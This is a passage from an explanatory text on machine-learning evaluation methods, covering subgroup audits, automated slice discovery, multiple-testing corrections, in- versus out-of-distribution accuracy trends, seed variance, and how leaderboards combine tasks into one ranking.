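Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*. Within seven months of the first audit, its three targets, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini found that these versions had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not examined did much worse:

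| | Error rate overall | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

This suggests that publishing results for each group pushed the audited companies to improve. It is weaker evidence of how well the new versions worked elsewhere, because both audits used the same photographs and the companies could have tuned their systems to them.

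### Searching through recorded properties

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to check. A hospital may have recorded dozens of properties for each case, and these can combine into thousands of slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) presents Slice Finder, a program that searches these combinations. It needs a loss for each case, which is a penalty for a poor prediction, and works as follows:

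1. Convert numeric properties into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29.
2. Form every slice with a single condition, such as "site 2", and compare the model's average loss there with its average loss on all other cases.
3. Keep the slices where the difference is large enough, and sort them from the largest slice to the smallest.
4. Test whether chance could explain each difference, and report the slices that pass.
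5. Add a second condition to each remaining slice, such as "site 2 and over 70", and repeat until there are enough slices to report. Skip any slice that lies inside one already reported.

Slice Finder measures the size of a difference as

effect size = (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √((variance in the slice + variance elsewhere) / 2)

If each error counts as a loss of 1, the effect size for A at site 2 is 0.125 / 0.34, or 0.37, which is between small (0.2) and medium (0.5) by a common rule of thumb. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in some of their experiments. At that setting, Slice Finder wouldn't report site 2 as a whole, even though A makes errors there almost three times as often as at site 1. The threshold therefore deserves as much thought as the metric.

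To compare two models, evaluators can replace the loss in a slice-finding program with the new model's loss minus the old model's. The program then searches for slices, or groups of cases, where the new model does worse than the old one.

Testing many slices, like comparing many models, risks false alarms. Even eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false positives, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. This suits a search where the number of tests isn't known beforehand.

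Nobody knows all the weak slices in a real dataset, so Chung and colleagues created some by picking random slices and flipping about half of their labels. Slice Finder's search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which can't report overlapping slices. Clustering similar cases did far worse, and the clusters' average effect size was close to zero.

A slice can pass all of Slice Finder's tests and still be of little use. In census data, the program reported 14,065 married people as a group whose incomes a model predicted poorly, which gives developers something to investigate. It also reported 94 people with a capital gain of exactly 3,103 dollars, a group too narrow to help them much.

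### Groups that nobody recorded

Slice Finder can't find a group if nobody recorded the property that defines it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) recounts an example from medical imaging, found by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often made mistakes on patients without drains, including untreated patients, for whom a miss could be fatal. If the hospital's records don't list drains, a breakdown by age or sex might not show the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification.

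The Domino method finds such groups in three steps. It first uses a network such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then clusters the images by their embeddings, true labels and predicted labels, so that a cluster tends to contain one kind of image and one kind of error. Finally, it chooses a phrase to describe each cluster. CLIP can also convert phrases into embeddings, so Domino takes the cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

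Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice the model was weak on. Some slices were rare in the training data, others had many wrong labels, and in others the class was correlated with something irrelevant, as collapsed lungs are with chest drains. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found. The researchers warn that a tool like this can give its users a false sense of security.

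For slices caused by a correlation, Domino's clustering did worse than sorting the images by the cells of the confusion matrix. This may be because, if a model relies on drains, many of its false negatives will be collapsed lungs without drains, so the list of false negatives already contains much of the slice. A hospital that has saved its item-level results can read through that list without special software.

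*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of Domino on a model that looked for enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. This version found 15 groups using one set of images. On another set, the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded properties such as sex, age and other diseases.

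Part of this wider range comes from the method itself, because the clustering uses the model's own predictions. The worst group consisted mostly of images the model had labeled positive. Its recall was 98% and its specificity 2%, as one would expect of any group selected that way.

Another, more worrying group contained an unusually large number of men with a high body mass index, and the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. Its accuracy on this group was 89%, slightly above its overall accuracy of 87%, so accuracy alone would have made the group look safe. The breakdown by sex showed almost no difference in recall, which was 48% for men and 46% for women.

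Bissoto and colleagues couldn't explain all the groups. The model's recall differed by 24 percentage points between two groups with similar recorded properties. *Beyond Metadata (2026)* likewise warns that groups found this way may remain "clinically opaque". Bissoto and colleagues suggest that an expert examine the images in such a group, and that doctors review these patients themselves in the meantime.

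*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* raises a further objection that networks learn to ignore variations that don't matter for their task, so their embeddings may not contain the subtle differences in image quality that cause errors. Using a separate network such as CLIP, as Bissoto and colleagues did, probably helps. Their groups were most strongly associated with how the X-ray was taken, such as the angle of the view. When they replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images, the gaps were about as large, but the groups had different characteristics. A single run of such a tool therefore gives only one of several possible lists of groups on which the model does poorly.

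### Finding weak skills in a language benchmark

For language models, the interesting slices are often skills. *EvalTree*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a way to find them in any benchmark with item-level results:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question tests.
2. Another model converts the descriptions into embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar skills, then divides each group again, until every question stands alone. The result is a tree.
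4. A language model names each group by summarizing the skills of the groups below it.

EvalTree then works down from the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold. For instance, if a model is weak at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, EvalTree won't report "algebra" as the weakness. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that require trigonometry.

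Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on generated results for imaginary models with ten known weaknesses, and it usually recovered the weaknesses better than two earlier methods did. They also trained a real model on new questions targeting the weaknesses EvalTree found. The model's accuracy in mathematics rose 2.5 times as much as it did after training on general mathematics questions, which is good evidence that the weaknesses were real. But they didn't correct EvalTree's statistical tests for the number of groups. Users have to compensate when they choose the threshold, and a long list of weak skills will probably include some false ones.

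A model's poor result on one group of cases can also point to a problem with the test. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On a group of questions about ethical and inclusive communication, some much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

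### How well the discovered slices match real ones

These tools have had mixed results in later tests. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several on four image datasets with known weaknesses. One of them, Waterbirds, mostly shows land birds on land and water birds on water, so models do worse on birds in the opposite setting. The table shows how Domino did with an ordinary image classifier on each dataset. The first column gives the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the real slice, a common measure of success. The second gives the same share for the whole discovered slice.

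| Dataset | Ten most typical images | Whole slice |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 61% | 49% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75% | 58% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 44% | 14% |

On Waterbirds, a person could guess what was wrong from the ten typical images, but the error rate for the whole slice would mostly reflect other birds. It is better to use the discovered slice as a hint, define the group by a property people can check, label the images for that property, and measure the error rate again.

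Konforti and colleagues' own method did better on most of the datasets, but it groups only the images the model got wrong, which makes pure groups of failures easier to find. It also works only with models that first predict named features, such as a bird's size, and needs training data with those features labeled.

The tests for these tools are fairly easy. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) points out that most benchmarks use image classification with simplified correlations, like the one in Waterbirds. *HiBug2* (2025) adds that the field has no standard evaluation and that real data has no list of true slices to compare against.

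Automatic labels are sometimes wrong, which distorts the error rate measured for each group. Suppose a model fails on 40% of images taken at night and 5% of the others. If only 70% of the images that a program labels "night" were taken at night, the measured error rate for that group will be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or 29.5%, instead of 40%. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions (2025)* uses the precision of each label (70% here) to correct for this, and ranks the groups by both the measured and the corrected error rates. To estimate the precision, someone has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

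The number of slices on a list is also a poor guide to the number of separate faults. *HiBug2* found that improving a model on one slice also improved it on others that overlapped with that slice. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues searched real datasets for Simpson's paradoxes, 20.3% to 47.8% of the paradoxes they found were redundant. If each site had its own type of scanner, for example, a breakdown by scanner would only repeat the breakdown by site.

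### Small slices and false discoveries

A search through many small slices will find some with alarming error rates. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how often such findings hold up. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions from several benchmarks, including 115 from LongBench v2, which covers long documents. They then searched one part of the results for properties linked to errors and checked those links on the rest.

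The LongBench v2 analysis covered 34 properties. In the first part of the data, error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of them, so an evaluator who stopped there would have had 20 findings to report. Only one difference was larger than chance would usually produce, according to a comparison with randomly shuffled labels, and it would not have passed a standard correction for the number of properties tested. On the held-out questions, that difference shrank from 36 points to 5.

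Their own method, JANUS, uses shuffled labels to decide which patterns to check on the held-out questions. It had no advantage over an older statistical method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In simulations of the LongBench v2 audit with no real patterns at all, JANUS reported at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time. Benjamini-Hochberg did so only 1.4% of the time, with the same check on held-out questions. It is also simple to apply. Sort the p-values of all *L* slices from smallest to largest, and find the last one that satisfies

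p-value ≤ *q* × rank / *L*

The evaluator then reports that slice and all those before it. The value *q* is the share of false findings among the reported slices that the evaluator will accept on average. With 20 slices and a *q* of 10%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 if it is the only one that qualifies, while the third smallest can be as high as 0.015. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of slices, would require a p-value of at most 0.0025 for every slice. It is the better choice when even one false finding would be a serious problem.

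Burnell and colleagues also recommend such corrections, along with large and varied tests and, where possible, naming the important features beforehand. Naming slices in advance is the easiest remedy because it keeps the number of comparisons small. A hospital with two sites, for example, has an obvious reason to plan a comparison between them before seeing any results. It can still search for other slices afterwards, but should confirm them on fresh cases, just as it would retest the winner among many models.

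Strict checks miss real weaknesses when the test is small. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of 115 to 160 questions and found that JANUS detected a true 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to detect it in about 80% of the simulations. A small test that finds no weak slices is therefore poor evidence that a model has none.

Suppose a model fails on 20% of the cases in one slice and 10% of the 800 other cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary test at the 5% level, the hospital needs about 140 cases in the slice. If it checks 20 slices and uses the Bonferroni correction, it needs about 290. For a rare group of patients, it may have to collect extra cases, then weight the group by its true share of all cases when it calculates overall accuracy.

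## Reading trends across many models

Researchers who test hundreds of models can plot one score against another to see, for example, whether models that do well on familiar data also do well on new data. A clear trend can save a buyer a lot of testing. But it averages over many models, and usually over many kinds of case, so it may not hold for a particular model or kind of case.

F, G and H are three more invented models. A hospital knows their in-distribution accuracy, measured on test items from the same source as the training data. It then tests them on 100 out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different source.

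| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Right on all 100 new cases | 62 | 67 | 72 |
| Right on 30 of these cases | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Right on the other 70 | 42 | 52 | 62 |

All three models do worse on the new cases. In-distribution accuracy correctly predicts their overall order, but on 30 of the cases that order reverses, with F right on two thirds and H on one third. G gets five fewer of these 30 cases right than F but ten more of the other 70, and H differs from G by the same amounts, so total accuracy rises from F to H and hides the reversal. If cases like the 30 made up more than 46% of the hospital's patients, F would be the most accurate of the three.

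### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured how well in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy. (This is not the Miller who wrote about error bars.) They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies as a point.

The points often fell close to a line once the researchers had rescaled both axes with the probit function. This function turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2, so a rise from 84% to 98% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. The trend is then

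probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ slope × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the rescaled out-of-distribution accuracies that the line accounts for.

| Training data and new test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), newly collected photos | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photos | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
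| Wildlife photos, other cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

One exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumors. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. With only two classes, guessing would score 50%. The scatter remained even when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model.

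Miller and colleagues concluded that if the trend holds for the kind of new data that matters, a buyer can choose the model with the best in-distribution score. They also wrote that some changes of data don't produce such a trend, and that researchers shouldn't work only on in-distribution accuracy.

One later study recommended concentrating on reducing in-distribution errors to help models perform well on new data. Many researchers also took the trend as evidence that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. A spurious correlation is a link that helps a model on its training data but fails elsewhere, like the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs. They argued that if models often relied on such links, some of the best in-distribution models should do badly on new data.

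### Where better models do worse

In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues directly challenged the view that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among versions of the same network, higher in-distribution accuracy tended to go with lower accuracy at the new hospital.

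The pattern was faint at first because the in-distribution accuracies hardly differed. It became obvious when the researchers added models from an unusual training method that pushes each copy to rely on different features. The researchers also found inverse trends on four of five further datasets using only standard training methods, which suggests that the unusual method did not create the problem. One of these datasets was Waterbirds, whose creators deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. Another contained abstracts of research papers, with test abstracts from a different period.

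Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier researchers could have missed the inverse trend. When they put all ten Camelyon17 networks in one plot and kept only the models with ten passes of training, the trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracies and very different accuracies at the new hospital. Researchers who keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores will see the same band and can't discover that a model with a slightly lower score would have done better elsewhere.

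They concede that the frequency of inverse trends is hard to estimate. Their results show that a buyer can't assume a positive trend, but they don't show that a negative one is likely.

### Searching for the cases behind a reversed trend

A positive overall trend may reverse for some of the cases, as it does for F, G and H. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches for such cases. It needs only the models' results, unlike slice-finding tools that search recorded properties.

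It starts with a correctness matrix, which holds the item-level scores (1 or 0) with one row per model and one column per out-of-distribution item. For a subset of *S* items,

selected accuracy of a model = number of items in the subset that it got right / *S*

OODSelect looks for the subset of size *S* with the lowest correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and selected accuracy (both on the probit scale). A correlation of +1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. With F, G and H and *S* = 30, the 30 cases in the example give a correlation of about −1.

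Trying every subset is impossible, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to pick 30 cases out of 100. OODSelect therefore relaxes the problem. Instead of being in or out, each item gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the program repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce

correlation + *λ* × (*S* − sum of the weights)²

The second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*, and *λ* sets its strength. The weights tend to end up near 0 or 1, which gives a subset, though not necessarily the best one.

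Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to find the subset and 20% to tune the search, and calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

Their most striking result comes from models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect any abnormality, then tested on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. The correlation was 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. An appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of that size. The table below uses only the appendix figures so that it can include rank correlations, which use only the order of the models and are therefore less sensitive to outliers.

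| Test data | All items | Correlation, all items | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 |
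| PACS (drawings of objects) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The result for PACS is weak. Even with only 250 drawings, the correlation is barely negative, and at 750 drawings it is zero. The rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models probably produce the slight negative trend. The same may be true of the Camelyon17 hospital. The conclusions hold under rank correlation for only some of the datasets, although Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave them unchanged. The X-ray result is among the more robust. With 50,000 images, 70% of the collection, the correlation is −0.83 and the rank correlation is −0.87.

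### What the percentages mean

The percentages in the table are the sizes of the subsets, not error rates. The two are easy to confuse. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis's account of the research from MIT, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best average model could be the "worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This means that the model could rank last on a subset of that size, not that it misdiagnoses 75% of patients.

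It also doesn't mean that the model does worse than the others on each of those patients. Suppose that F, G and H all get the same 42 of the other 70 cases right. Adding these to the 30 cases gives a subset of 72, on which F gets 62 right, G 57 and H 52. The correlation is still about −1, so one could say that H is the worst model for 72% of the new data. But H is right on 52 of these 72 cases and does as well as F and G on the 42 added ones. A large subset can therefore show this correlation even when the models do equally well on most of its cases.

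Correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose on the subset. If F, G and H had got 16, 15 and 14 of the 30 cases right, the correlation would again be about −1, but few buyers would care about differences this small. To judge the harm, buyers need the models' accuracies on the subset.

### Would any search find a negative trend?

OODSelect looks for the lowest correlation, so a sceptic may object that it will always find a negative one. With enough images, the weaker models will by chance get some right that the stronger ones get wrong, and collecting those images would produce a negative trend.

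The negative trend also appeared in the held-out models, which played no part in the search. This is the best evidence that the trend wasn't just luck with one set of models. A stricter test used different families of network design for the search and the final check. The trend was weaker, but the conclusions stayed the same.

Another control used random subsets of the X-rays. Their correlation was about 0.84 at most of the larger sizes, so taking a subset doesn't by itself reverse the trend. Salaudeen and colleagues also collected the items that the most models got wrong, to check that OODSelect wasn't merely finding difficult cases. They describe the correlation on these items as near zero, which is true of many subsets but not all. On the 7,500 hardest X-rays it was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect's choice. On 5,000 images from the Camelyon17 hospital in the table, the hardest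 items gave −0.44 and OODSelect −0.43, so difficulty alone could account for OODSelect's result there. At 60,000 images, the results differed clearly, with +0.54 for the hardest items and −0.62 for OODSelect.

These controls leave several things open:

- The researchers held out models but not images. Their results show that other models of the same kinds fail on the same X-rays, not that the pattern would recur among new patients.
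- A hospital can't yet recognize the affected patients. One label, for certain conditions of the lung lining, applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all of them, which is too small a difference to serve as a rule. When the researchers had AI models describe the selected images in other datasets, they got suggestions such as "frost" and "motion blur", but the results were inconsistent.
- The cause may not be a spurious correlation. In a yes-or-no task, a model that reads a mislabeled X-ray correctly counts as wrong, so better models score lower on mislabeled images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, also showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the trend negative.
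- The trend depends on the model pool. General vision-language models, which the researchers had not trained on these datasets, showed a positive correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't make such models robust, since both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

In one version of the paper's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend is "often an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of case. In the conference proceedings version, they write "can be an artifact", which fits the evidence better. A buyer with three candidate models needs to test them on local cases, because a trend across thousands of other models can't show which of the three will do best there.

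### One recipe, many different models

Researchers also average over training runs. The earlier comparison of BERT copies showed that two runs of the same training recipe (the model design, dataset and instructions) can produce models with different errors, but papers often report only the average.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items.

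The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. An average over the runs would describe the training procedure but would be almost no help in judging the particular copy that someone downloads.

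Comparing the models answer by answer on the ordinary test wouldn't have exposed the difference either. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 items. All 100 models got 6,526 of the items right, and all 100 got another 526 wrong. Separating the models that had learned some grammar from those that matched words required items on which the two approaches give different answers.

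Later work suggests that these are two distinct kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the two groups lie in separate "basins", which roughly means that gradually changing the weights of a model in one group into those of a model in the other produces worse models along the way.

Some variation between training runs is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller size, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. Picking the 15% of runs with the best validation scores improved test accuracy by only 0.09 points over the average. For the larger size, the two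 standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation between runs would remain on an unlimited test set.

### Performance profiles

The problem is especially serious in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. An algorithm called OTR had higher published scores than one called DER, but the 100 runs suggested that DER may be better. Papers usually reported the median score across games, which took about 50 to 100 runs to estimate precisely, more than most projects can run.

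They recommend plotting a performance profile, which shows the whole distribution of scores. For every possible score *τ*,

profile at *τ* = share of runs, averaged over all tasks, that score above *τ*

Suppose two invented recipes, P and Q, each have 20 runs on one task, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 that of an average human. Every run of P scores 0.7. Fourteen runs of Q score 1 and six score 0. Both average 0.7, but their profiles differ:

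| Share of runs scoring above | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The curves cross, so neither recipe is better for every purpose. A team that can train Q several times and keep the best run may prefer Q, while one that can train only once may prefer P. Real profiles cross too. On a longer Atari benchmark, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow that beat score thresholds above 2, but fewer that beat thresholds below 2.

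Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to give a stable result. But it would score Q at 0.9 and P at 0.7 because it discards five of Q's six failures, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who worries about failed runs.

The more familiar error bars can also hide failures. Q's average plus or minus one standard deviation covers about 0.2 to 1.2, which leaves out every failed run. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.5 to 0.9. With 2,000 runs it would narrow to between 0.68 and 0.72, though 30% of the runs would still fail.

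Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and their scores fell more than one standard deviation from the average. Only about 32% of all the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution.

Tanaka and Mahmood see a drawback in performance profiles too. A profile that pools many tasks doesn't show whether a recipe always fails on the same few tasks or sometimes fails on all of them, and drawing one for every task produces too many plots to read. They propose a single number per task instead:

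spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

P has a spread of 0% and Q has one of 100%. The spread is also not enough on its own, because a recipe with 70% failures would have the same spread as Q. Reporting the median as well would distinguish the two.

In the same paper, ordinary image classifiers had a spread of at most 5%. That is reassuring for use on familiar data, but the 100 BERT models were just as consistent until the test items changed.

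### Newer evidence from language models

Training a large language model even twice is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scores on some tasks fall into two clusters, depending on the random seed. If 10% of small models and 90% of larger ones learn a task, the average score climbs from 10% to 90%, even though each model either can or can't do it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar results for ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Scores jumped when a model learned where in the text to look for the information a task required.

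van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give a calmer picture. They examined 50 training runs, also ten at each of those five sizes, and found that training generally proceeded very consistently, with a few outliers. This is compatible with large differences on particular tasks.

Larger models don't always behave more predictably. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds. It still varied substantially when the researchers kept the data in the same order and changed only the initial weights.

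An average over benchmarks can be stable across training runs even when the score on one of them is not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial sequences of symbols improves a model with 3 billion parameters. Across three seeds, the gain in the average score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with only one run could have concluded that the method harms grammar or that it helps. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tried a similar method on smaller models in several languages. The method often helped in some of the three runs of the same setup but not in others.

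The seed can matter for safety as well. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on ordinary instruction data, five times per recipe, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The extra training made the models more harmful in every run, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A company that adapts a model this way should run the safety test on the copy it plans to release, and repeat it whenever it retrains.

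## Combining many tasks into one ranking

Leaderboards often cover dozens of tasks, so their makers need a rule that turns many scores per model into one order. With *n* tasks and *m* models in the pool, the usual rules are:

mean score = sum of the model's scores / *n*

mean rank = sum of the model's ranks / *n*, where the best model on a task has rank 1

mean win rate = average over tasks of (number of other models it beats / (*m* − 1))

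mean rescaled score = average over tasks of (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

Mean score gives a percentage point the same weight on every task, whether a model improves from 30% to 31% or from 98% to 99%, so tasks on which the models differ widely have the most influence. Mean rank and mean win rate give each task the same influence, but a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40. Rescaling each task's scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 preserves the relative gaps within a task, but the full range counts as 1 even when the best and worst models differ by a single point of accuracy.

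### How a weak model can change the winner

Suppose we run two invented models, X and Y, on five tests, and later add a third, Z. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Y | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Z | 40 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 65 |

Model X beats model Y by ten points on each of three tasks, and Y beats X by ten points on each of two others. All four rules rank X first until model Z is added to the comparison.

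| Rule | Leader before Z | Leader after Z |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | X, 70 to 68 | X, 70 to 68 |
| Mean rank | X, 1.4 to 1.6 | Y, 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Mean win rate | X, 60% to 40% | Y, 70% to 60% |
| Mean rescaled score | X, 0.60 to 0.40 | Y, 0.88 to 0.60 |

Adding Z moves Y ahead of X into first place, even though Z is worse than Y on every task. With ranks, this happens because Z scores between Y and X on tasks 4 and 5, which drops X from second to third on both. With rescaled scores, it happens because Z does so badly on the first three tasks that Y's ten-point deficit to X shrinks from the whole range of scores to a fifth of it.

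Without ties, a model's mean win rate equals (*m* − mean rank) / (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of models being compared, so mean rank and mean win rate always produce the same order.

The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 language models on the world history questions in MMLU by averaging their ranks for accuracy, response time and answer length. When Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, was added, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

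The maker of Y could use this effect deliberately by also submitting a weaker version of Y, which might help Y as Z did.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote and the models are the candidates. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. If a benchmark uses only the order of the models on each task, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

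- No single task always determines the overall order.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of orders, with at least three models.

Mean rank and mean win rate break the third condition, as Z showed.

The theorem doesn't cover mean score, which uses the size of the gaps as well as the order. A model's mean score doesn't depend on the other models, but X's two-point lead means something only if ten points on task 1 are worth as much as ten on task 4. Rules that the theorem doesn't cover can also have the same problem, as with rescaled scores, where adding Z still changed the winner.

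The fourth condition is also stronger than most benchmarks need, because real tasks and metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings of the models. Gordienko and colleagues use this fact to defend pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it wins on more tasks or metrics. For example, if model X beats model Y on three of five tasks, X ranks above Y whether or not model Z is included in the comparison.

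Pairwise majority can produce a cycle, in which case no ranking agrees with all the pairwise results. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

To see how often this happens, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics in every MMLU subject. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The 93.7% overstates how consistent the method is, because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the answer. When the metrics were one version of accuracy, time and length, the share was 80.8%.

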